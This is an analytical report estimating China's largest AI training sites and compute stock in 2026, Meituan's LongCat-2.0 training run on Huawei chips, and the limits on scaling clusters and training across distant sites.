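China probably has a larger AI site than Horinger. The data-centre company VNET runs a campus called Bayin in Ulanqab, about 100 kilometres to the east. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts it at 123,000 H100e and 221 megawatts, a size it reached in December 2025 when its fourth building opened. The campus is projected to reach 388,000 H100e in September 2027, when nine buildings should be running.

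Epoch AI lists ByteDance as both the owner and user of Bayin's chips but marks both entries as speculative. VNET has described the campus as built for large language models and said that it handles training requests.

| Site | Likely user | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayin | ByteDance (speculative) | Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 557 |
| Horinger | not listed | Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
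| Zhangbei | Alibaba | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 189 |

On these figures, Bayin has one and a half times Horinger's compute. But Epoch AI seems to have treated the two sites differently. It mentions no occupancy discount for Bayin, and its estimate of compute per megawatt is higher there than for Horinger's Building 5, which opened late enough to hold only 910Cs. If Bayin's 221 megawatts had Building 5's ratio of about 480 H100e per megawatt and an occupancy of 76%, the site would have about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger. Horinger would then have more compute than Bayin once Building 2 opens.

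But Bayin may have grown since then. Epoch AI's latest image, from May 2026, shows a fifth building that lacks only its roof. At the pace of the earlier buildings, it would open by the end of the year. The four running buildings average about 31,000 H100e each. Bayin is therefore the best candidate for the largest site, though its lead over Horinger is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. A reasonable estimate of its size is 123,000 H100e. If all of Bayin could work on one run, it would supply 2.8e26 FLOP in 90 days.

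The third site in the table, Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei in Hebei province, has almost the same IT power as Horinger but well under half the compute. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that it uses Nvidia H20s. Globaia (2026), which republished Epoch AI's data, puts the number at 213,211, about one in seven of the H20s that ChinaTalk estimates China bought. The H20's strength is its memory, so the site could be much better at serving users than one would expect from its 32,000 H100e.

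The estimate for Zhangbei also depends heavily on which chips the analysts assume it uses. In a table from June 2026, Epoch AI gave the site about 130,000 H100e, which would have put it ahead of Bayin. By mid-July the estimate was 32,000. The analysts probably changed their assumption about the chips, because an error in measuring the fans is unlikely to change an estimate fourfold. At 169 megawatts, the earlier estimate also works out to 1.3 kilowatts per H100e, about what a chip of the H100's class needs.

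### Compared with the largest sites abroad

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the world's largest AI data centre by compute. When the Horinger study appeared on 6 November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger's capacity at "just 7%" of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's directory has a newer figure for Colossus 2 of 1,475,000 H100e, which makes Horinger's capacity 5.5% of Colossus 2's and Bayin's 8.3%.

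Most of this gap comes from size. Colossus 2 has 7.3 times Horinger's IT power and gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt, which together give it 18 times the compute. Xataka concludes that China's bottleneck is chips, not electricity. The empty racks in the Horinger zone fit that explanation, although weak demand could also account for them.

Horinger and Bayin are only about one to two years behind the world's largest single sites. According to Epoch AI's June table, the record stood at 80,000 H100e in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that level. Bayin's 123,000 H100e would have been a world record until February 2025, ten months before the campus reached that size. But the record has doubled every seven months since 2024, so even these lags mean a large difference in compute.

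Chinese companies may also have access to a larger site outside China. The same table lists DayOne Nusajaya, a campus in Johor, Malaysia, at 280,000 H100e in January 2026, more than twice Bayin's total. Epoch AI does not name a user for the site. If a single Chinese company rents most of it, the campus could hold the largest cluster available to a Chinese developer, though November's US rule makes that access less secure.

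### Room for a million accelerators

Announcements often give much larger numbers than any of these estimates. Envision, a Chinese energy company, has built what Xataka calls the world's largest building for AI data centres, in Ulanqab, and says it can hold a million accelerators. A million chips at Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts each would need 1.5 gigawatts of IT power, almost seven times what Bayin has. That many chips would also be two thirds of all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Without evidence of chips and power on site, the building can't be counted towards the compute available for a run in December.

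Z.ai, a Chinese developer of language models, is further along with its site. Tom's Hardware, citing a Bloomberg report based on one unnamed source, writes that Z.ai has finished building a one-gigawatt data centre for training its GLM models on Chinese chips and switched part of it on. If the chips are 910Cs, as at Horinger, filling the site would take 475,000 to 665,000 of them, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. ChinaTalk's count for the whole country was 650,000, so Z.ai is unlikely to fill the site soon. Filling a quarter to a third of it would be enough to overtake Bayin, but the report does not give the share in operation.

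The same gap between plans and chips exists across the region. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, calculated in May that operating projects made up 7.46% of Inner Mongolia's planned investment in computing. Further west, companies planned to put more than 115,000 of Nvidia's H100s and H200s into 39 new data centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. American export rules restricted the sale of those chips to China, so it was unclear where the companies would get them. Even with all the chips, the 39 sites would hold slightly less compute in total than Epoch AI attributes to Bayin alone.

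Some future sites may not be used for training either. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in another Inner Mongolian campus, but TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants the chips for answering users.

Advertised compute can mislead even when the chips are in place. In March 2026 Shenzhen opened a cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, which Digital Today rates at about 11,000 petaflops. That would be 1,100 trillion operations per second per chip, well above the 910C's 16-bit rate and well below its assumed 8-bit rate. The number of chips is easier to interpret. At 0.76 H100e each, they come to 7,600 H100e, a sixteenth of Bayin. About 50 institutions have signed up to share the cluster.

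### One site's share of the stock

The discount for dispersion is the largest site's share of the stock on Chinese soil, which depends on the national count.

| Estimate of the stock inside China | H100e | Bayin's share |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | 1.8 million | 6.8% |
| ChinaTalk's count plus 2026 deliveries, December 2026 | 2.6 million | 4.7% |
| Institute for Progress, without rented chips | 3.6 million | 3.4% |

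The last row subtracts about 1 million H100e of rented compute from the think tank's total of 4.6 million. ServerNews reported both figures. Bayin had the same 123,000 H100e in spring as in Epoch AI's October update, so the first row compares figures from about the same time. The fall to 4.7% assumes that the fifth building has not opened. With another 31,000 H100e from that building, the share in December would be 5.9%.

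By any of these counts, a run that has to stay on one campus could use less than a tenth of the country's chips, even before other limits apply. Bayin, Horinger and Zhangbei, which lie within about 300 kilometres of one another, together hold about 236,000 H100e, or 9% of the December stock. Some of the other sites are as small as Shenzhen's. Government policy has encouraged this spread. Since 2021, the "Eastern Data, Western Compute" project has steered data centres towards inland areas with plenty of wind and solar power, including Zhangbei.

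This discount overlaps with the one for chip mix. If Bayin uses only 910Cs, its 123,000 H100e equal about 162,000 chips, a quarter of the 650,000 that ChinaTalk counted. Adding the 430,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 reduces the share to 15%. An analyst who has already limited a run to 910Cs should therefore assume that the largest site has 15 to 25% of them, not 5 to 7%.

Epoch AI has certainly missed some sites. It estimates that its directory covers 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30 to 78%, and most of the sites it lists are American, so its coverage of China is probably lower. Finding more sites would not raise the national total, because ChinaTalk did not calculate that total by counting chips site by site. A missed site would change what one run could use only if it were larger than Bayin, so finding another hundred small sites would make no difference.

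A Huawei site with double Bayin's compute would be hard to hide because it would need about 320,000 910Cs, more than 400 megawatts of power and cooling equipment to match. Epoch AI thinks large data centres are more likely to be reported, and that most of the data centres it misses are under 100 megawatts.

A site full of smuggled Nvidia chips could be much less conspicuous. About 50,000 Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each, would match Bayin's compute. If they delivered as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2, they would need only about 105 megawatts, close to the size at which Epoch AI starts to miss sites. They would make up roughly a fifth of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Gathering that many in one place would probably take a smuggling scheme as large as those in the Supermicro or Megaspeed cases.

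## Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and the limits on cluster size

One training run could use all of Bayin's 123,000 H100e only if the chips worked as a single cluster, and no developer has disclosed a run on Chinese chips close to that size. The largest disclosed run produced LongCat-2.0, a language model that the food-delivery company Meituan released on 30 June 2026. Meituan says it used more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, which were probably equivalent to about 17,000 H100e, or a seventh of Bayin's total. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) describes LongCat-2.0 as the largest model so far to complete full training on Chinese-made chips.

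### What Meituan disclosed

Meituan says in its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. A launch-day report by 杨 (2026), *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, gives more than 30 trillion tokens. Meituan also says the run had no rollbacks (returns to an earlier saved state after training goes wrong) and no unrecoverable jumps in the model's error. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, considers the account technically feasible but points out that outsiders can't verify it.

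Meituan's launch statement put the chip count at 50,000, according to The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The model card gives neither the number of chips nor their maker. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, quotes a different description from Meituan, "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods". A superpod is a group of tens to thousands of chips connected by very fast links. Even at 300 chips each, 20,000 superpods would need 6 million chips, more than the 4.4 million in ChinaTalk's table for the whole country, so Meituan must have meant tens of thousands of chips arranged in superpods.

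Meituan did not name its chip supplier, but it said it used the Huawei Collective Communication Library, software that moves data between Huawei's chips. The supplier is therefore almost certainly Huawei. It is less clear which Huawei chip Meituan used.

### From tokens to days

The compute follows from the model card and the usual rule:

6 × 48e9 active parameters × 35e12 tokens = 1.0e25 FLOP

With 30 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 8.6e24. Cunningham also arrives at 1.0e25 and notes that a model with all 1.6 trillion parameters active would have needed 33 times as much. The rule omits the comparisons between tokens, but these probably add little. Meituan trained on texts of up to a million tokens, but these totaled hundreds of billions of tokens, only around 1% of the data, and the model compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones.

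Cunningham converted the compute into time by assuming that Meituan used Huawei's Ascend 910B, that utilisation was 30%, and that the cluster made progress for 40 to 75% of the elapsed time. The rest went to failures, restarts and delays. His base case is about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. A peak speed of 400 trillion operations per second, the top of the published range for the 910B, gives this result if 57% of the time was productive:

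1.0e25 / (400e12 × 0.30 × 0.57 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.7 million accelerator-days

The lower rating that ChinaTalk's conversion implies, about 330 trillion, would require 69% instead.

Meituan's own figures provide a check on the training time without any assumption about the chip. 杨 reports that the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day once running steadily. At one trillion a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days. This is close to Cunningham's 33 days and fits the "more than a month" in Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a third-party summary of Meituan's blog.

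Thirty-five days on 50,000 chips is 1.75 million accelerator-days, or 42 million accelerator-hours. An early version of the model card gives the figure as "millions of accelerator-hours", which looks like a mistake. The job would take over 8 million hours of 910B time even at 100% of the chip's rated speed, and no real run gets near that speed. The technology site i-SCOOP gives "millions of accelerator-days", which fits the arithmetic much better.

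### Which chip?

Cunningham identified the chip by its memory. Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. The Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes and the Ascend 950 series has 112 to 144, so he concluded that Meituan had used the 910B, which has 64, or a comparable chip. BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* gives roughly 60 gigabytes of device memory per accelerator, which also fits the 910B.

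But the 910C may fit too if Meituan counted each of its two dies (separate pieces of silicon) as an accelerator, because each die has 64 gigabytes of memory. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that online observers inferred that the chip was the 910C partly from the 64-gigabyte figure and partly from the speed of the network links. The cluster's layout also favours the 910C. Meituan's superpods have up to 48 machines, and at eight chips per machine that makes 384 chips, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a superpod built around the 910C.

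The analyst TP Huang named a third candidate, Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoDs, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. This is the least likely of the three, because the 950 chips have too much memory and arrived too late. *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？* (赵, 2026) reports that a preview of LongCat-2.0 was already online under another name at the end of April 2026. Huawei scheduled the 950DT, the version suited to training, for the fourth quarter.

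The daily token count helps compare the candidates. To process a trillion tokens a day on 50,000 accelerators, each one must perform 67 trillion useful operations per second.

| What the 50,000 accelerators were | H100e in total | Share of 16-bit peak in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910Bs | 17,000 | 20% |
| Single dies from 25,000 Ascend 910Cs | 19,000 | 17% |
| Whole Ascend 910Cs | 38,500 | 8.5% |
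| Ascend 950s | 25,000 | 13% |

Whole 910Cs would have run at less than a tenth of their rated speed, a poor result for a team that had been adapting its software to Chinese chips since 2023. The chips were therefore probably either 910Bs or single dies, which give nearly the same total. The lower figure, 17,000 H100e, is reasonable to use.

### More chips, more failures

In a synchronous run, one broken chip can stop all the others. If every chip is equally likely to fail on a given day, a cluster with ten times as many chips stops ten times as often.

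The best-known public record of training interruptions is in Meta's report on its Llama 3 model (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or 7.8 a day. That is one for every 2,100 days of a single GPU's work. At the same rate, a run on 50,000 chips would stop about every hour and a run on 500,000 about every six minutes.

How much training time this costs depends on how long each stop lasts. A developer regularly saves the state of the model in a checkpoint. After a failure, the operator has to find and replace the faulty part, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. Frequent checkpoints mean less repeated work, but writing them can also hold up training. If T is the running time between interruptions and D is the total time lost to each one, then:

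productive share = T / (T + D)

Meta reported that it spent more than 90% of its run on effective training, so each interruption wasted at most about 20 minutes on average. The table applies that loss, and a tenth of it, to larger clusters with the Llama 3 failure rate.

| Chips in the run | Interruptions per day | Time between them | Productive share, 20 minutes lost each time | Productive share, 2 minutes lost each time |
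|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (Llama 3) | 8 | 3.1 hours | 90% | 99% |
| 50,000 (LongCat-2.0) | 24 | 61 minutes | 75% | 97% |
| 162,000 (Bayin, if all 910Cs) | 77 | 19 minutes | 48% | 90% |
| 500,000 | 237 | 6 minutes | 23% | 75% |

With slow recovery, the largest cluster in the table has three times as many chips as the one at Bayin but does only about one and a half times the work, because its productive share is 23% instead of 48%. With fast recovery, it does about two and a half times the work. No fixed number of chips makes training impossible, but recovery time has to fall roughly in step with the growth of the cluster.

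Weaker chips make the problem worse. LongCat's cluster had about the same rated compute as Meta's 16,384 H100s but needed three times as many accelerators. If a 910B fails as often as an H100, Meituan had three times as many interruptions. The 910B may well fail more often. An industry source told 赵 that clusters of Chinese chips are not very stable during training.

There are several reasons why a newer system might do better than the Llama 3 rate suggests. Its operators can keep spare machines ready, save checkpoints without pausing the calculation, or continue with fewer chips while someone repairs the broken ones. Meituan says it used this last method, elastic scaling, along with automatic recovery, and cut its average daily failure rate by more than 70%. If Meituan had started from the Llama 3 rate, it would have ended with about seven interruptions a day on 50,000 chips. But it didn't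 publish the rate it started from, so the 70% can't be compared with anyone else's record. (Elastic scaling also means that the number of chips at work may have changed during the run.)

Meituan's previous large model, LongCat-Flash, trained on tens of thousands of accelerators, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). BestHub's *How LongCat‑Flash Achieves Record Speed and Efficiency for a 560B MoE Model* puts the availability of that run at 98.48%, or about 22 minutes of downtime a day. This is far higher than the 40 to 75% that Cunningham assumed for LongCat-2.0, though availability may not account for work that a cluster has to repeat after a failure.

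Some faults don't stop a run. A chip can return a wrong number without any error message, and synchronous training then spreads the damage to every copy of the model. This is more likely to happen in a run that uses more chips. Meituan says it wrote deterministic versions of its calculations, which give the same bits every time they run on the same input. Engineers can then repeat a suspicious calculation on another chip, and any difference points to a fault. Deterministic versions are often slower.

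### Communication and batch size

Even if nothing broke, doubling the chips would not double the speed. In the simplest arrangement, a developer puts a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips. Each group processes its share of a batch, the set of tokens that the model learns from in one step, and then all the groups combine their updates. If the batch stays the same size and the number of groups grows, each group has less to calculate but must exchange updates as large as before.

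Suppose a training step on 10,000 chips takes 10 seconds of calculation and 1 second of communication. On 100,000 chips, the calculation takes 1 second and the communication still takes at least 1 second. The step falls from 11 seconds to at least 2, so ten times the chips give at most 5.5 times the speed.

Engineers can hide part of this delay by letting chips calculate while data is on the way. BestHub reports that for LongCat-Flash, Meituan split the work of each mixture-of-experts layer into two blocks, so that chips could calculate one block while sending data for the other. That reduced the communication that chips had to wait for from 25.3% to 8.4%. If these are shares of the total time, each step became about 18% shorter. Mixture-of-experts models need this overlap more than other models because every token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back at each of these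 layers.

The other way to keep more chips busy is to enlarge the batch, but this brings diminishing returns. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how to change the parameters. Once the estimate is good, more tokens barely improve it, and the model still takes only one step. McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off for reaching a given quality with two approximate formulas:

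steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch / critical batch)

The critical batch is the size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens.

For example, if the critical batch is 100 million tokens, a run on 50,000 chips with a batch of 50 million needs 3 times the minimum steps and 1.5 times the minimum tokens. With 500,000 chips and a batch of 500 million, each chip does the same amount of work per step. The run then needs only 1.2 times the minimum steps, so it is 2.5 times as fast, but it uses 6 times the minimum tokens, four times as many as before. No number of extra chips could make it more than 3 times as fast as the original run.

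If the developer instead keeps the batch at 50 million tokens, the steps become very short. At LongCat's speed per chip, 50,000 chips would finish a step of a model with 48 billion active parameters in 4.3 seconds, while 500,000 chips would each calculate for only 0.43 seconds per step. To keep up, all 500,000 would have to exchange updates more than twice a second.

These limits loosen for larger models. A model with ten times the active parameters needs ten times the computation per token, so it can keep ten times as many chips busy with the same batch size. The critical batch size also grows as a model improves during training, so long runs can use larger batches in their later stages. A very large cluster is therefore best used to train a much bigger model rather than to finish a LongCat-sized one in a few days.

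### What the superpods did

Meituan's cluster was a set of superpods joined by a slower network. Tabbit's summary describes direct links between all the machines inside a superpod, and between superpods RoCE, a form of Ethernet that lets one machine read and write another's memory directly. With eight chips per machine, 50,000 910Bs would fill about 130 superpods, or about 65 if Meituan counted single dies.

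This layout helps because some kinds of traffic are much heavier than others. Tokens move between experts at every layer, which requires fast links, so an engineer would try to keep the experts for one copy of the model close together. Copies exchange updates once per step, and a slower network is less of a problem for that traffic. Meituan says the superpods raised pre-training throughput by about 30%. By that figure, a run that took 35 days would have taken about 45 without them.

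The superpods also helped with memory, which Meituan called its main bottleneck. During training, the chips have to store the parameters, the pending changes to them, and the running averages that guide later changes. Together these usually take 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, or 19 to 26 terabytes for 1.6 trillion parameters. Storing one full copy takes 300 to 400 chips with 64 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results. A superpod of 384 such chips has 24.6 terabytes.

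Meituan therefore divided the work in six ways. It split the experts, the data, the text sequences, the layers and the calculations within a layer, and added its own method for a 135-billion-parameter table of common token patterns. It also saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Utilisation figures exclude this repeated work, so limited memory lowers a chip's measured efficiency even when its arithmetic units are busy.

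### Utilisation on Ascend chips

The 30% utilisation that Cunningham assumed comes from Huawei, which reported it for a tuned run of its Pangu Ultra MoE model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. 赵 reports that in June 2026 a Shenzhen team, working with Huawei engineers, retrained all the parameters of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on a cluster of 910Cs. The run reached more than 30% utilisation and completed over 1,500 steps without interruption.

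The Shenzhen job was post-training, which refines a finished model and, in this case, was far shorter than a full pre-training run. It also took a lot of preparation. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), probably the technical report on the same project, spends about a dozen pages on improving kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. Nvidia's users can get many of these ready-made. The industry source who spoke to 赵 named missing kernels and immature software as major obstacles to training on Chinese chips.

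LongCat's 20% utilisation is lower than Pangu's, and its run was more than eight times the size. Larger clusters tend to lose efficiency, but Meituan's memory shortage and its deterministic calculations could also explain the difference. Meituan says that it increased utilisation by a factor of 1.5 during the project, again without giving a starting point. If 20% was the final value, utilisation would have started at about 13%. Because the trillion tokens a day is a minimum, the true figure is probably somewhat above 20%.

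For a large run on Ascend chips, 30% utilization is thus closer to a good result than to a typical one, and it doesn't account for time lost to failures. In 90 days, LongCat's 17,000 H100e would supply 3.9e25 FLOP at 30% utilization, but only 2.6e25 at the 20% that Meituan's figures imply. The same correction would reduce a 90-day run on all of Bayin from 2.8e26 to 1.9e26 FLOP.

### Clusters of 100,000 chips and more

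Chinese hardware companies advertise clusters larger than Meituan's. At a July 2026 conference in Shanghai, the server and supercomputer maker Sugon showed the Dawning 8000. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it the first domestically produced AI cluster with 100,000 accelerator cards. Huawei showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD at the same event.

The number of cards is a poor measure of compute. Sugon is a major shareholder in the chip designer Hygon, so the Dawning 8000 may well use Hygon's chips. ChinaTalk rates each of these at 0.17 H100e, so 100,000 would come to 17,000 H100e, the same as LongCat's cluster. They would also be almost two thirds of all the Hygon chips in ChinaTalk's count. A faster chip would raise the total, but the cluster would still have twice as many parts that can fail as Meituan's.

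No developer has publicly reported training one model across all 100,000 cards. A cluster's owner can instead divide it among many customers, as with Shenzhen's cluster of 10,000 chips. Exhibiting a system or connecting its network is much easier than keeping one job running on it for months. Meituan's team started with about a thousand domestic cards in 2023 and took roughly three years to reach 50,000.

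Huawei has announced plans for an even larger cluster. Each Atlas 950 SuperPoD would hold 8,192 Ascend 950DTs (about 4,100 H100e), and 64 SuperPoDs would form a "SuperCluster" of more than 520,000 chips. Larger superpods should help with communication because 50,000 chips would fill only about six of them, so less traffic would have to cross the slower network between superpods. But they wouldn't reduce the number of chips that can fail. At the Llama 3 rate, the full SuperCluster would have about 250 interruptions a day.

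The SuperCluster also can't be built by December 2026 if Epoch AI's production estimate is right, because this year's 320,000 950DTs would be only about three fifths of the chips it needs. One or several SuperPoDs could be built by then. Four would match the rated compute of LongCat's cluster with about 33,000 chips instead of 50,000.

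## The Future Network Test Facility and training across distant sites

A developer that needs more chips than its largest campus holds can try to train one model across several campuses. In December 2025 China opened the Future Network Test Facility, which some accounts say makes this possible on a national scale. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) described it as a computing pool 1,243 miles (2,000 kilometres) wide, in which the country's top centres can work as one system at 98% of a single centre's efficiency. If that held for large training runs, one run could use most of the 2.6 million H100e in China instead of the 123,000 at Bayin.

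China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) describes the Future Network Test Facility as an open testbed with more than 55,000 kilometres of optical links across 40 cities, where companies and researchers can try out new network designs. The 2,000 kilometres is the distance in the efficiency claim, not the extent of the network.

The claim goes back to *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily about the facility's opening in Nanjing on 3 December. According to one sentence near the end, computing pooled over 2,000 kilometres is up to 98% as efficient as a single data centre with the same amount of compute. The article doesn't identify a test or give the number of chips.

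The reporter watched a file transfer that day. Engineers sent 72 terabytes of radio telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in about 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days over the ordinary internet. (The 699 days imply a connection of under 10 megabits per second, slower than most home broadband.) They used two channels of 50 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), one with reserved capacity and one without. When they added 50 Gbit/s of competing traffic, the reserved channel kept its speed and the other fell from 42 Gbit/s to less than 1. Reserved capacity is useful for training because a synchronous run has to wait whenever its link slows down.

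### A test on 24 chips

The 98% probably comes from a test that 周, 孙 and colleagues (2025) described four months earlier in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper on pooling compute by Purple Mountain Laboratories and a Jiangsu institute for future networks. The white paper gives the same distance and percentage, but that doesn't prove it is the same test. The newspaper also mentions training a model with over 100 billion parameters in steps of about 16 seconds, while step times in the white paper's two-site tests range from about 54 to 215 seconds.

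Zhou and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 101 billion parameters on 24 Nvidia H20s, split between data centres in Qingyang in the north-west and Hangzhou near the east coast. In the common unit, 24 H20s are equivalent to fewer than four H100s. The team compared the training speed with that of 24 H20s at a single site.

| Two-site test | Seconds per step, one site | Seconds per step, two sites | Efficiency |
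|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 30 texts | 60.7 | 68.4 | 89% |
| Batch of 30, calculating while sending | 60.7 | 64.4 | 94% |
| Batch of 128 texts | 210.4 | 214.8 | 98% |
| Batch of 30, competing traffic, no reserved capacity | 60.7 | 171.1 | 35% |
| Batch of 30, competing traffic, reserved capacity | 60.7 | 70.2 | 86% |
| Batch of 30, link limited to 0.4 Gbit/s | 60.7 | 185.3 | 33% |

The team split the model by layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. Chips at one site calculate the first layers and send their intermediate results to the other site, which calculates the rest. Corrections then travel back the same way. The batch is split into small pieces so that both sites can work at once. Some chips are still idle at the start of each step, while the first pieces arrive, and again at the end. The largest batch gave the best result because a larger batch has more pieces, so the idle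 time takes up a smaller share of the step.

Very little data crossed the link. The reported parameter count fits the standard layers of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. In that model, the intermediate result for each token is 4,096 numbers. At 2 bytes each, the 2.1 million tokens in the large batch come to 17 gigabytes in each direction, or about 0.65 Gbit/s over 210 seconds. The last row of the table supports this estimate, since training slowed to a third of its normal speed when the link could carry only 0.4 Gbit/s.

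The test shows that 2,000 kilometres of fibre doesn't have to slow down a small job that sends little data. It is weak evidence about a run with thousands of times as many chips.

### What has to cross the link

The usual way to train a model across two large sites is to put full copies of it at each and combine their updates after every step. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of LongCat-2.0, one full set of 16-bit updates is 1.6e12 × 2 bytes = 3.2 terabytes, or 25.6 terabits.

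| Link | Time to send 3.2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 50 Gbit/s (one channel in the Nanjing demonstration) | 8.5 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s | 4.3 minutes |
| 1 Tbit/s | 26 seconds |
| 3.2 Tbit/s | 8 seconds |

Distance adds little delay compared with the time needed to send the data. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 2,000 kilometres of fibre, while sending the data at 1 Tbit/s would take about 2,500 times as long. Moving the sites to within 100 kilometres of each other would save less than a hundredth of a second per exchange.

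Distance does have an indirect effect, because it delays the detection of lost packets. At 1 Tbit/s with a 20-millisecond round trip, the sender transmits 2.5 gigabytes before it can detect a loss. Some fast data-centre protocols then resend much more than the missing packet. Long links therefore need reserved capacity or careful congestion control.

The delay itself is a problem for some kinds of traffic. When several chips share the calculation within one layer, they have to exchange results at every layer, many times per step. 周 and colleagues estimated that this requires response times of microseconds, thousands of times shorter than a trip across the country, and kept that traffic within single servers. The exchange between experts in a mixture-of-experts model also has to stay inside a site.

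LongCat's 50,000 chips would finish a batch of 50 million tokens in about 4.3 seconds. Two sites working at that pace would need 26 seconds to exchange the resulting updates over a 1 Tbit/s link. They would need about 6 Tbit/s to send all the updates while calculating the next batch.

Mixture-of-experts models are particularly demanding to train across distant sites because the amount of calculation depends on the active parameters, while the updates cover all parameters. A conventional model with 48 billion parameters would need about as much calculation per token as LongCat-2.0 but produce only 96 gigabytes of updates, one thirty-third of LongCat-2.0's total.

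Splitting the model by layers, as in the 24-chip test, doesn't avoid the problem at scale. Pipeline traffic grows with the number of tokens, while the size of the updates depends only on the number of parameters. With batches of 500 million tokens and intermediate results of 8,192 numbers per token, a very large cluster would send 8.2 terabytes in each direction at every step, more than twice the full set of updates.

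### Merging less often

Another option is to exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts from an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps, for example 500, without contacting the others.
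3. Each site subtracts the starting parameters from its current ones, which gives the total change it has made.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the shared starting copy, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds, and begins the next round from the result.

If the sites merge their models every 500 steps, they send a five-hundredth of the usual traffic. At 4.3 seconds per step, 500 steps of LongCat-sized training take about 36 minutes. Exchanging 3.2 terabytes over a 100 Gbit/s link then adds 4.3 minutes, or 11% of the total time, and over a 1 Tbit/s link it adds about 1%. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, rounds the changes to 4 bits, which cuts the data to a quarter. It also merges one part of the model at a time while training continues, which avoids most of the remaining delay.

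The drawback is that the copies drift apart during a round, and their average may be worse than one model trained in lockstep on the same data. In the original DiLoCo experiments, eight copies matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but the models had at most 400 million parameters. Google researchers later found that the loss of quality shrinks as the model gets larger but grows with the number of copies, which favours a few big sites over many small ones.

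Infrequent merging has a second advantage for large clusters. In a synchronous run, a broken chip in one city stops the chips in every other city. If each site trains alone for half an hour, the others can continue while one recovers, provided they don't have to wait for it at the next merge. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) develops the method in this direction.

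Low-communication training could even combine rented chips in Malaysia with chips in China, which is impractical in a synchronous run. The developer would still need permission to use the foreign chips, and the copies of the model would probably run on different makes of chip.

### The largest runs over the internet

Several groups have used low-communication methods to train models over ordinary internet connections, which are far slower than the links between large data centres.

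| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Who could join | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | approved participants | completed |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | – | approved participants | still running in March 2026 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | – | anyone | competitive with centrally trained models |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | anyone | 63% of central efficiency |

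*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest of these models. Its participants used SparseLoCo, a relative of DiLoCo that sends only a small selection of the changes. The model did about as well on standard tests as LLM360 K2 and Meta's LLaMA models, which their developers trained in single clusters. The Covenant team suspects that the remaining differences come from the data and the training recipe rather than the slow links. But the team didn't also train its own model in a single cluster, at least for this comparison, so the effect of the network is hard to isolate.

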